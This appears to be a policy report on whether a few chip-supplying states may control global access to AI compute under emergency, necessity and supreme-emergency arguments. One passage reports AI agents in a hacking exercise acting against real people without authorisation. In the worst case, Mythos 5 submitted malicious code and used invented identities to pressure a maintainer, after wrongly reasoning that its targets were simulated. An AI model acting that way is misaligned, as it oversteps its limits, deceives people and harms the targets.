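# Emergency Arguments for Control of AI Compute by a Few States

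## Who controls AI chips, and what the emergency argument says

AI compute is the stock of specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A few states can decide who gets it, because the firms that design the most advanced chips, make them, or build the machines for making them are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan (the "supplier states"). People elsewhere increasingly depend on what those governments allow, and hardly any of them can vote there. This report uses "unrepresentative control" to mean states' control over access to compute for people who have no vote or voice in those states.

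Governments defend chip controls on several grounds, such as military rivalry and commercial advantage. Another defence, the emergency argument, holds that advanced AI might kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control, and that a state able to prevent a danger of that size may act without first asking everyone its actions affect. The argument draws on older ideas from law, the ethics of war and environmental policy, but every version of it depends on the same facts about who makes chips and how dangerous AI is.

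### The supply chain

Training an advanced model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send across borders, but chips are physical objects, so a government can stop a shipment. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add that computing power is easy to measure and that large installations are hard to hide, since frontier training often takes thousands of chips in one energy-intensive data centre. Most important here, they note that a small number of firms dominate several steps of chip production.

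Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that provide well over half of the AI computing power on the market. Other American firms such as AMD, Google and Broadcom account for much of the rest. Huawei designs the leading Chinese alternatives.

Most of these companies own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips to order. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the other 8 per cent. Taiwan's share is now lower because TSMC has since started production in Arizona, but the leading designers still depend on TSMC.

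A foundry in turn needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. ASML builds its light sources in San Diego, which gives the US government some control over a Dutch product. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix alone had more than half the market in 2025.

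No state controls the whole AI chip supply chain, but the chain is so narrow that whoever controls one link has something close to a veto, and the United States has some control over several. China is the country best placed to build its own chain, and it already makes AI chips on older lithography machines, though at lower quality and volume. The finished chips are concentrated too. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, cites a 2025 count in which the United States had most of the world's AI supercomputers and China came second.

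### How a licence follows a chip abroad

The simplest export control refuses to let goods cross the border. The American system, which the Commerce Department runs under its Export Administration Regulations, goes much further because the legal duty still applies to an item after it leaves the country.

US law covers a chip that an American company designs, TSMC makes in Taiwan and a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys, even if the chip never enters the United States. It does so through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods that foreign plants make with American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced foundry relies on all three. A separate rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, often 25 per cent. If the Malaysian operator sells the chip to a company in Indonesia, the sale is a re-export and may need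 an American licence. Giving the chip to another company in Malaysia, or putting it to a new use there, counts as a transfer within a foreign country and may also need a licence. Whether a licence is required depends on the destination, the recipient, where the recipient's parent company has its headquarters, and what the chip will be used for.

A foreign firm that ignores these rules risks fines, prosecution and the loss of American supplies, which is often the worst threat. The threat has led foreign firms to comply. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers, even though TSMC is a Taiwanese firm and makes chips in Taiwan. Allied governments have their own licensing systems. The Dutch government has withheld permission to ship EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands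 and Japan both began to require licences for some less advanced equipment.

Officials have also applied export law to the models themselves. In June, Buntz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that a US export-control directive was keeping the public from using Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

### Why this needs a defence at all

Few people think a state needs other countries' permission to keep its own goods at home. States refuse to sell weapons, grain and software, usually without wronging the would-be buyer. If chip controls did only this, there would be little need for the emergency argument to justify them.

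The controls also apply outside the United States. The operator in Malaysia owns the chip but may still need an American official's permission to pass it on. In the Huawei case, the US government decided whether the seller and buyer could trade with each other, though neither had any part in choosing that government. This is much closer to making law for foreigners than to refusing to do business with them.

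A defender can reply that buyers knowingly accept the licence conditions when they buy the chip, as a tenant accepts a ban on subletting. That reply has some force against the Malaysian operator but almost none against Huawei's customers, who signed nothing. Even the operator's acceptance is poor evidence of consent, because a tenant who dislikes the lease can rent elsewhere, while a buyer of frontier chips mostly has to take the only terms on offer.

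Another reply is that states routinely apply their laws beyond their borders, in competition law, bribery law and sanctions. Other governments have long objected to this, so the fact that it is common hardly settles whether it is acceptable. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and the administration dropped the measure within months.

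Compute is a harder case than most because chip rules affect people in other countries who have no say in them. An American who dislikes a rule can vote, lobby or sue, while a Brazilian university that can't get chips because of it can ask its own government to complain. But an AI catastrophe would also cross borders, and people in Brazil would be among its victims. They have something to gain from a control that works, so the emergency argument deserves a hearing from them as well as from Americans.

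### What people fear, and the evidence in 2026

Two catastrophes dominate the debate. The first is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report, which had an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, records deep disagreement among experts, some of whom think human extinction is a plausible outcome while others dismiss the whole scenario. The second is misuse that causes mass casualties, especially through biological weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds great-power war and a lasting global dictatorship to these dangers. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and think extinction is a likely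 result of the present course.

There is strong evidence that AI models contain dangerous knowledge, but mixed evidence about how much it helps an attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. They also cite a trial in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found small effects or none. Most of these trials were small, and laws and treaties rule out a realistic one. An attacker still has to find equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

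Several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in a new family, including the low-cost one, as "High capability" in biological and chemical risk and in cybersecurity. That label is a precaution under OpenAI's own framework and does not establish that anyone could build a weapon with the models.

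According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three things together: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the chance. They judged that current systems lacked the ability. Agents failed on long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware. But their evidence stops before December 2025, and they reported that the length of tasks agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months.

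In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported that AI agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had live internet access, and the developers' usual cyber safeguards were off. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer noticed and refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records no real-world harm.

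In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent behaviour.

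This case is good evidence that a capable model will sometimes cross a line it can identify, and that people monitoring it can't rely on the reasons it gives. But one alert volunteer was enough to stop it, so the case provides no evidence that such a model could resist people trying to stop it. Serious cases also appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier break-ins to real systems, all during tests with a misconfigured internet connection. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, though most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

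The timing of the danger depends heavily on whether AI can take over AI research. If it can, each generation of models helps to build the next. UK AISI warns in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that progress could then outpace the ability to assess risks and test safeguards, but says nobody knows how far or how fast this will go.

The best direct test so far of whether AI can automate AI research had a negative result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best effort achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

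Evidence that seems to point the other way came a month later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

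The two findings are compatible, because an AI can double the pace of research that people direct and still be poor at directing it. Together they suggest that fully automated research had not arrived by autumn 2026. They also suggest that there may be less time to see it coming than there was a year earlier, though neither finding shows when a catastrophe would happen.

Not everyone who looks at this evidence sees an emergency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* ranks crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the mostly Chinese group that contributed to the report for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. The triggers of catastrophic risk "remain insufficiently understood", according to the report, but it still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release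 and keeping the means to shut systems down. The contributors don't represent any government, but China is the main target of chip controls, and some well-informed people there accept that the danger is possible without treating it as the first priority.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the emergency argument runs:

1. The danger from advanced AI is grave.
2. It is near, or it is of a kind that nobody can safely wait for.
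3. Control of compute would reduce it.
4. No route that relied on the consent of those affected would work in time.
5. The control does less harm than it prevents.

Therefore supplier states may control other people's access to compute without their consent.

The evidence above supports the first premise, that the danger is grave, if "grave" refers to how bad the outcome would be, but how likely that outcome is remains very uncertain. The evidence supports the "cannot wait" half of the second premise better than the "near" half. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may act too late.

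Premise 3 is weaker than its defenders usually admit. Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favour governing compute, list ways it can fail: better algorithms that need fewer chips, small specialised models with dangerous abilities, smuggling, and customers who build their own supply chain. Specialised models are already a concern in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 23 per cent of the best biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. More than 60 per cent of those were fully open source, and chip controls cannot recall them. All the models that UK AISI and Anthropic caught attacking real systems came from American companies. Denying chips to other countries would not prevent a loss of control at an American company, so the supplier state would also have to restrain its own developers.

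The best support for premise 4 comes from Wilkinson and colleagues, who judged in March 2026 that the politics of AI made binding coordination close to impossible. The United States saw no reason to bind its own industry, and China would not let outsiders inspect model weights and training. They expect that only a crisis would change this, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety, and they want treaty texts ready in case one happens. But if agreement fails partly because the leading supplier state won't accept limits on itself, that state is badly placed to argue that agreement was unavailable. Even a deal between the United States and China would leave out most of the people whom chip controls affect.

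Premise 5 can be put as a small inequality. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without the control and p′ the chance with it. Let H be the harm of the catastrophe and C the harm the control does. Then, in expectation, the premise is true when

(p − p′) × H > C.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from taking H to be human extinction, because almost any reduction in risk then seems to outweigh almost any cost. But C can include catastrophes too. If the control raises the chance of a comparably terrible war by q, H appears on both sides, ordinary costs hardly matter, and the question becomes whether p − p′ is larger than q. Barnett and Scher, who are deeply worried about extinction, compare an internationally agreed halt with an American project to dominate AI alone. They rate the American project's risk as high for loss of control, war and dictatorship, and low only for misuse. They rate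 the halt's risk as low for everything except a lasting bad regime, which they rate as medium. So a person can fully accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject control by one state.

Even if all five premises are granted, the conclusion follows only with a moral principle under which such facts make the control permissible, and versions of the argument use different principles. Necessity is the claim that an otherwise wrongful act was the only way to avert a greater harm, so it depends on premises 4 and 5. Supreme emergency, the philosopher Michael Walzer's term for an imminent danger to a community's survival and deepest values, depends mainly on premises 1 and 2, because only an extreme and close danger could override ordinary moral limits. Precautionary arguments require less proof of the danger, so they depend on premise 1, the "cannot wait" half of premise 2, and the claim that the precaution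 is not itself the bigger hazard. The last version ranks safety above consent as a basis for political authority. It depends on premises 1 and 3, since a government that cannot make people safer cannot claim authority on that basis.

### Justified, excused, or entitled to rule

"Permitted" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either justified or excused. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who, caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think the hiker acted rightly, though he owes the owner for the furniture. His act was justified, meaning that it was not wrong in the circumstances. If a driver is forced at gunpoint to take bank robbers to safety, many would say that helping them was wrong but that she has an excuse and is not fully to blame.

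Whether a chip control is justified or merely excused affects how others may respond to it. Other states have reason to help with a justified control, and a firm that smuggles chips past it is obstructing something right. If the control is only excused, outsiders may resist or evade it without guilt. An excuse also suits a frightened decision under pressure much better than it suits a licensing system. A government that renews such a system every year has had time to think, so it needs a justification.

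A legitimate authority has the right to make rules of a certain kind, and the people under those rules have some duty to obey them even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. The blizzard does not give the hiker that authority. He may use the cabin while the storm lasts, but he may not rent out the rooms or decide who sleeps there next winter. Similarly, a real emergency might justify blocking a particular shipment of chips without giving the United States a general right to decide what a Malaysian company does with the chips it owns.

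## Necessity in ethics and in international law

Feinberg's hiker may break into the cabin under the principle of necessity, which philosophers also call the choice of the lesser evil. International law has a rule of the same name for states, with stricter conditions. A supplier state could appeal to either to justify stopping other people from getting chips.

### Choosing the lesser evil

Moral necessity has three conditions. The harm averted must be greater than the harm done, there must be no less harmful method that would work, and the act must actually avert the harm. A hiker who breaks a cabin window to escape the cold meets the first condition because his life matters more than the window. He would fail the second if an unlocked barn stood next door, and the third if the cabin had no roof and he would freeze inside anyway.

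An act justified by necessity may harm people who have done nothing wrong. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, contrasts two cases. In one, a man can save a victim only by killing the villain who is attacking her. The villain has made himself liable to that harm, so nobody owes his estate an apology or compensation. In the other, a man rushing to save an infant from a precipice knocks over a bystander, bruising his ribs. The rescuer acts permissibly, but he infringes the bystander's rights and owes him something afterwards.

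Chip controls mostly harm bystanders. A Brazilian university that wants chips for medical research threatens nobody, so a supplier state can't justify refusing it as it would justify stopping an attacker. Rodin points out that harms to attackers aren't summed. If fifty villains attack one victim, all fifty are liable to defensive harm. Because harms to bystanders are summed, anyone defending a chip control must count every delayed research project and every lost sale in every affected country, even though each is tiny beside a catastrophe.

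Rodin also considers the probability that the harm inflicted will avert the harm feared. A single refusal looks hard to justify on this count, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that refusing fifty to a university barely changes the chance of catastrophe. A defender can answer that the rule should be judged as a whole, since a developer could assemble a large cluster from many small purchases. That answer works only for buyers whose chips might end up in such a cluster, and only if a milder rule, such as a duty to report where chips are, would let too many chips reach one.

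### What the rescuer owes

The hiker should pay for the window, but philosophers disagree about why. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, gives two explanations of why the break-in is permissible. One is that the owner's property right never included a right to exclude people who would die without the cabin. The other is that the owner does have a right against the hiker, but the hiker's survival outweighs it, and the duty to repair the window is the "moral residue" of the overridden right. Similarly, supplier states owe foreign buyers nothing if the buyers never had a claim to trade chips freely in an emergency, but owe them something if the buyers had one and safety outweighed it.

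Spafford rejects the idea that whoever infringes a right always takes on a special duty to pay. In one of his cases, a computer glitch sends someone an email giving her permission to do something, and she does it, at a cost to the apparent sender. She has wronged the sender, but she acted on good evidence, and it seems unfair that she alone should bear the cost. A government that blocked chips on good evidence of a danger that turned out not to exist could make the same argument. But the Malaysian operator who lost money would be just as blameless, so the argument is no reason to leave him with the whole loss. It better supports sharing the cost among everyone the control was meant to protect.

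A supplier state might also say that it owes the operator nothing because the control protected him too. *Compensating beneficiaries* argues against this kind of reply. Its main example is military intervention, which may injure people it also saves from an atrocity. Those people can still have a claim to compensation for the injury, even if the intervention left them better off overall.

### Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility

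The legal version of necessity is in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001 and published with a commentary. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice had already accepted the main conditions, in an earlier draft, as part of customary international law. A state that has broken an international obligation may plead necessity only if all of these are true:

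- The act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest.
- A grave and imminent peril threatened that interest.
- The act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owing, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not rule out the plea.
- The state did not contribute to the situation.

The Commission kept the rule narrow because states have abused it. When German troops marched into Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, the chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. Article 25 does not excuse military action of that kind, so a state that bombed a foreign data centre would have to justify the attack under the separate law on the use of force.

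A state that pleads necessity also implies that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful, as the Court told Hungary in the case described below. Governments that think their chip controls are lawful have little reason to concede this, and they can instead invoke the security exceptions in trade law, which require no such concession.

The "essential interest" condition is easy to meet. The Commission counts the safety of a civilian population and the preservation of the environment as essential interests, and it allows a state to act for an interest of the whole international community. Preventing mass death clearly qualifies, though protecting Nvidia's market share does not. The plea also doesn't cover any part of a control that goes beyond what the danger strictly requires.

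*Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as the breach of an obligation to a "less imperilled State". That fits an oil spill, where one country's beaches are in danger and another country owns the ship. An AI catastrophe, however, would endanger everyone. The supplier state could still plead necessity, since the interest it protects may be a common one, but the usual reason for trusting its judgment over others', that it has more to lose, would no longer apply.

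### Uncertain and distant peril

The leading case on uncertain danger arose from a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of two dams on the Danube. A power plant at Gabčíkovo would release water in bursts at times of peak demand, and a dam downstream at Nagymaros would even out the flow. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its share and then abandoned the Nagymaros dam. It feared for the plants and animals of the floodplain and for the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. But its Academy of Sciences had found that nobody knew enough to say whether the damage would happen, and it recommended long further study.

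The Court accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest but rejected its plea of necessity. It held that neither serious uncertainty alone nor fear of a possible peril can establish that a peril exists. The peril must also be imminent, which normally means close in time. A distant peril can count as imminent, but only if the evidence shows, when the state acts, that it is certain and inevitable. Hungary's fears were mostly about the long term, and many depended on how operators would run the plant, which the two governments had not yet settled.

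Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube on its own territory. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice found both countries in breach of their obligations and told them to carry out the treaty in light of events since 1989.

This judgment weakens a supplier state's case. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) want governments to regulate AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but they accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether it is one. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That result is striking, but it shows only that many researchers are afraid, as Hungary's scientists were. Druzin and colleagues base their proposed duty to regulate on precaution and the right to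 life, which don't require the same proof. Even Barnett and Scher's view that extinction is a likely result of the present course falls short of "certain and inevitable".

The defender's best reply comes from the commentary to Article 25, where the International Law Commission accepts that experts will often disagree about environmental dangers or the safety of large structures. Some uncertainty about the future doesn't defeat a plea of necessity if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. For example, engineers who find an unexploded bomb under a street know there is a danger even though they don't know whether the bomb will go off.

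Experts still disagree about whether AI in general poses a catastrophic threat. A plea of necessity could be stronger if it concerned a specific model. If evaluators had shown that a model weeks from release could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, a state could point to an established and imminent peril, and to the data centre running the model. Its plea would cover cutting off that data centre, but would not extend to the hundreds of unrelated licence applications waiting at the Commerce Department.

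### The only way

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began to spill oil. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal argument, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. Oil was already in the sea, so nobody had to argue about whether the danger was real. According to the International Law Commission, no state protested, and the Commission treats the bombing as part of the evidence that international law accepts necessity.

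Under Article 25, a state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one, and the Commission counts cooperation with other states as an option. The Court thought Hungary could have tipped gravel into the river to protect the riverbed and purified river water for Budapest. It also noted that ongoing negotiations might have changed the project or extended its deadlines.

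By late 2026 governments were also negotiating about AI. In September the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Both governments' statements, quoted by ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contain no limits on what anyone may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents' summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement.

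Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the incident channel was still only a concept and that the two sides had not agreed who would decide what counts as a serious threat to national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had made clear that chip export controls were not on the agenda.

Britain proposed something broader on 30 November. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and is kept from bad actors. None covers who gets chips, though negotiators could add that.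 As G20 members, Brazil and Indonesia would have a seat at the negotiation, but Malaysia would not.

Defenders of unilateral control can reply that all this is too slow. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Burnham himself as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report of a Politico story, mentions real difficulties: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A method that is merely inconvenient still counts as an alternative under Article 25, but not if it would produce an agreement only after the catastrophe.

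Canada acted on similar reasoning in 1995. It believed that the regional fisheries organisation had failed to protect fish stocks off the Canadian coast, so its officials boarded and seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas. The European Community protested at once. Within six weeks the two sides had signed an agreement on conserving the stocks, and Canada had promised to release the ship and stop applying its rules to Spanish and Portuguese vessels. Spain took Canada to the International Court of Justice, but the court held that it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful. The case suggests that unilateral action can sometimes speed up an agreement, but it is weak support for unilateral action that no agreement follows.

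An older case is a better model for the defenders. In 1893 Russia feared that unrestricted hunting would wipe out a population of fur seals. With the hunting season about to begin, it banned sealing in part of the high seas, where it had no jurisdiction. It called the ban provisional and said it was willing to negotiate a lasting agreement with Britain.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Four years later, it was holding talks with China about AI that excluded those restrictions. Washington may have feared that a safety measure would be traded away for soybean sales. That worry is fair, but a government that will not discuss its chip controls cannot credibly say that discussion has failed. The "too slow" reply would be much stronger from a state that had offered terms and been refused or put off.

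### Other states' interests, and a danger made at home

A supplier state must also avoid seriously impairing other states' essential interests. Refusing one shipment to one company would not do that, but denying a country advanced compute for a decade might, if its hospitals, industry and cyber defences came to depend on AI.

This condition is stricter in the text of Article 25 than in the commentary. The International Law Commission's commentary explains it as a weighing of interests, in which the interest the state protects must outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment. Human survival would outweigh almost any other interest. But the text makes no exception for a state that seriously impairs another's essential interest to protect a greater one. The Court did not have to settle the point in Hungary's case because the plea had already failed.

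Supplier states have more trouble with the rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. Hungary had asked to slow the dam project down in 1983, asked to speed it up in early 1989, and suspended work three months later. The Court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the emergency had been real, because it had helped cause the situation "by act or omission". The same objection could apply to the United States, which is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models are among those that people fear most, and the United States has let them keep building more capable ones.

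Defenders can say that private companies, not the government, build the models, but a failure to restrain those companies could well be an omission of the kind the Court meant. Defenders can also cite the Commission's requirement that a contribution be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". This might help the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms supply machines and materials for all kinds of advanced chips and whose own AI developers are well behind the American ones. It is hard to see how it would help the United States, which has the leading developers and the broadest chip controls.

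Ethics is more forgiving than law towards those who helped create the threat they are responding to. Rodin treats a defender's own responsibility for the threat as one factor among many, whereas under Article 25 a substantial contribution defeats the plea outright. Someone who carelessly starts a fire may still break a neighbour's window to get people out, and most people would think worse of him if he didn't. But he can't claim necessity for the window while he keeps feeding the fire. A supplier state that denied chips to foreigners and left its own developers unrestrained would be doing much the same thing. It would also have failed to restrain those developers first, which it could do without foreign consent.

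### Ending the measure, and paying for it

A successful plea of necessity suspends an obligation without cancelling it. Under Article 27, the state must comply again once the necessity ends, and if the danger only partly recedes, it must comply as far as it can. A state that imposed chip controls because of a dangerous model would therefore have to loosen them as safeguards improved, even if some danger remained.

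Article 27 also leaves open whether the state must compensate others for material loss. The International Law Commission considers it proper in certain cases to make compensation a condition of the plea, because otherwise a state could protect its own interests and leave an innocent country to bear the loss. Hungary accepted from the start that it would have to compensate Czechoslovakia even if its plea succeeded. The Commission sets no formula and expects the state that pleads necessity to agree the amount with those affected. American export law offers foreign buyers no compensation when officials refuse a licence.

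It is less clear whether necessity can justify a control that lasts for years. Article 25 sets no time limit, so a long danger could in principle excuse a long breach. But the justification can end while the conduct continues, as happened in a dispute between France and New Zealand. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, and France later agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years. It then flew one of them, Major Mafart, home for medical treatment without New Zealand's consent. The tribunal applied the related plea of distress, which covers danger to individual lives. It accepted that the medical emergency could justify removing him, but held that France broke its obligations by not sending him back when the emergency ended. It also treated a good-faith effort to get New Zealand's consent as one of the conditions for the plea.

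A licensing system raises a problem that Major Mafart's case did not. Necessity protects a state from blame for particular conduct, so the state would have to show, for each refusal, that there was a peril and no alternative. An American official who rejects a Malaysian company's re-export because the buyer's parent is in the wrong country is applying a general rule, and usually has no such evidence. A defender of licensing can reply that a danger which returns with every shipment needs a general rule, just as a city needs a fire code before any building burns. That is true, but a city council has the authority to make a fire code. A state pleads necessity when it has acted without authority, and a successful plea doesn't give it the authority to make general rules.

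After the *Torrey Canyon*, governments dealt with the same difficulty by treaty. A 1969 convention gives coastal states a standing power to act against damaged ships on the high seas when a serious oil spill threatens their coasts. They must normally consult the state where the ship is registered first, but they may act at once in extreme urgency. Their measures must be proportionate, and they must pay for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. The states that joined agreed to these terms in advance, whereas supplier states have no comparable agreement with most of the countries whose access to chips they control.

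## Supreme emergency and harm to bystanders

Necessity may allow Feinberg's hiker to break a window, but few people think it allows him to kill the cabin's owner for her coat. Many moral theories hold that an ordinary weighing of harms can't justify deliberately killing innocent people. The doctrine of supreme emergency concerns the rare cases in which even that rule might be overridden. A supplier state could use the doctrine to argue that a danger great enough to override the rule against killing civilians should easily override a foreign company's claim to buy chips.

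### The two conditions

Winston Churchill described Britain's position in 1939 as a supreme emergency, and Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, turned the phrase into a doctrine. He thought an absolute ban on attacking civilians was too much to expect of a people facing destruction. He also rejected what he calls the sliding scale, which lets a side break more of the rules of war the more just its cause is, because nearly every army believes in its cause and so would have an excuse. His own maxim falls between these positions: "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall".

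In a supreme emergency, the danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. Military defeat alone doesn't qualify, since it may only mean losing a province or paying large reparations. Walzer's *Emergency ethics* (1988), a lecture at the US Air Force Academy, restated the second condition as a threat to a community's deepest values and its survival.

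His main example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942. France had fallen, German armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany itself. They could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that of the planes that managed to attack their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. The smallest target they could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city, so the government began to target cities. By early 1942 it had ordered crews to bomb built-up areas, not docks or aircraft factories.

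Walzer thinks Britain could justifiably "wager" the definite crime of bombing German civilians against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory. But he holds that the emergency had passed by July 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany. The raids continued until the spring of 1945 and killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them after the bombing had, in his view, ceased to be justified.

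Walzer holds that the rule against killing civilians stays in force even during the emergency. Leaders who override it violate rights their victims still have, and they are murderers, "though in a good cause". Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, also stresses that the argument concedes this violation. The leaders do what they ought to do and are still guilty, so the position doesn't fit neatly into the division between justified and excused acts. Walzer sees a trace of that guilt in Britain's treatment of Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, who received no peerage after the war when other well-known commanders did. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to tell the country openly that the bombing was wrong.

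### Where the threshold lies

Philosophers call this kind of view threshold deontology. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Threshold deontologists agree, but only until the stakes are high enough, after which the consequences determine whether an act is right. If the threshold for killing one innocent person is saving a thousand others, an official must let 999 people die rather than kill one, but may kill that person if one more is in danger.

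Critics call such a threshold arbitrary because there is no argument for setting it at a thousand rather than nine hundred or five thousand. They also call the view incoherent because, if consequences can settle the matter at a thousand, it is hard to see why they couldn't at 999.

The charge of arbitrariness is less serious. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes old enough to stay at home alone, yet some children are clearly too young. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, suggests a structure that handles the charge of incoherence better than Walzer's. In the moderate deontology she recommends, the killing of innocents always counts heavily against an act, but consequences count too and very occasionally outweigh it. The threshold is the point where one set of reasons outweighs another, so no second morality takes over there. Lund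 (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's version as tightly limited and consistent with the rest of his thought.

The threshold is harder to set for AI because the stakes are so large and the probability is so uncertain. If the stakes are measured in expected deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people comes to about 8,000 deaths, well over the threshold of a thousand. Almost any speculative danger to humanity would then permit killing. If the rule required near-certainty instead, nobody could act until it was probably too late.

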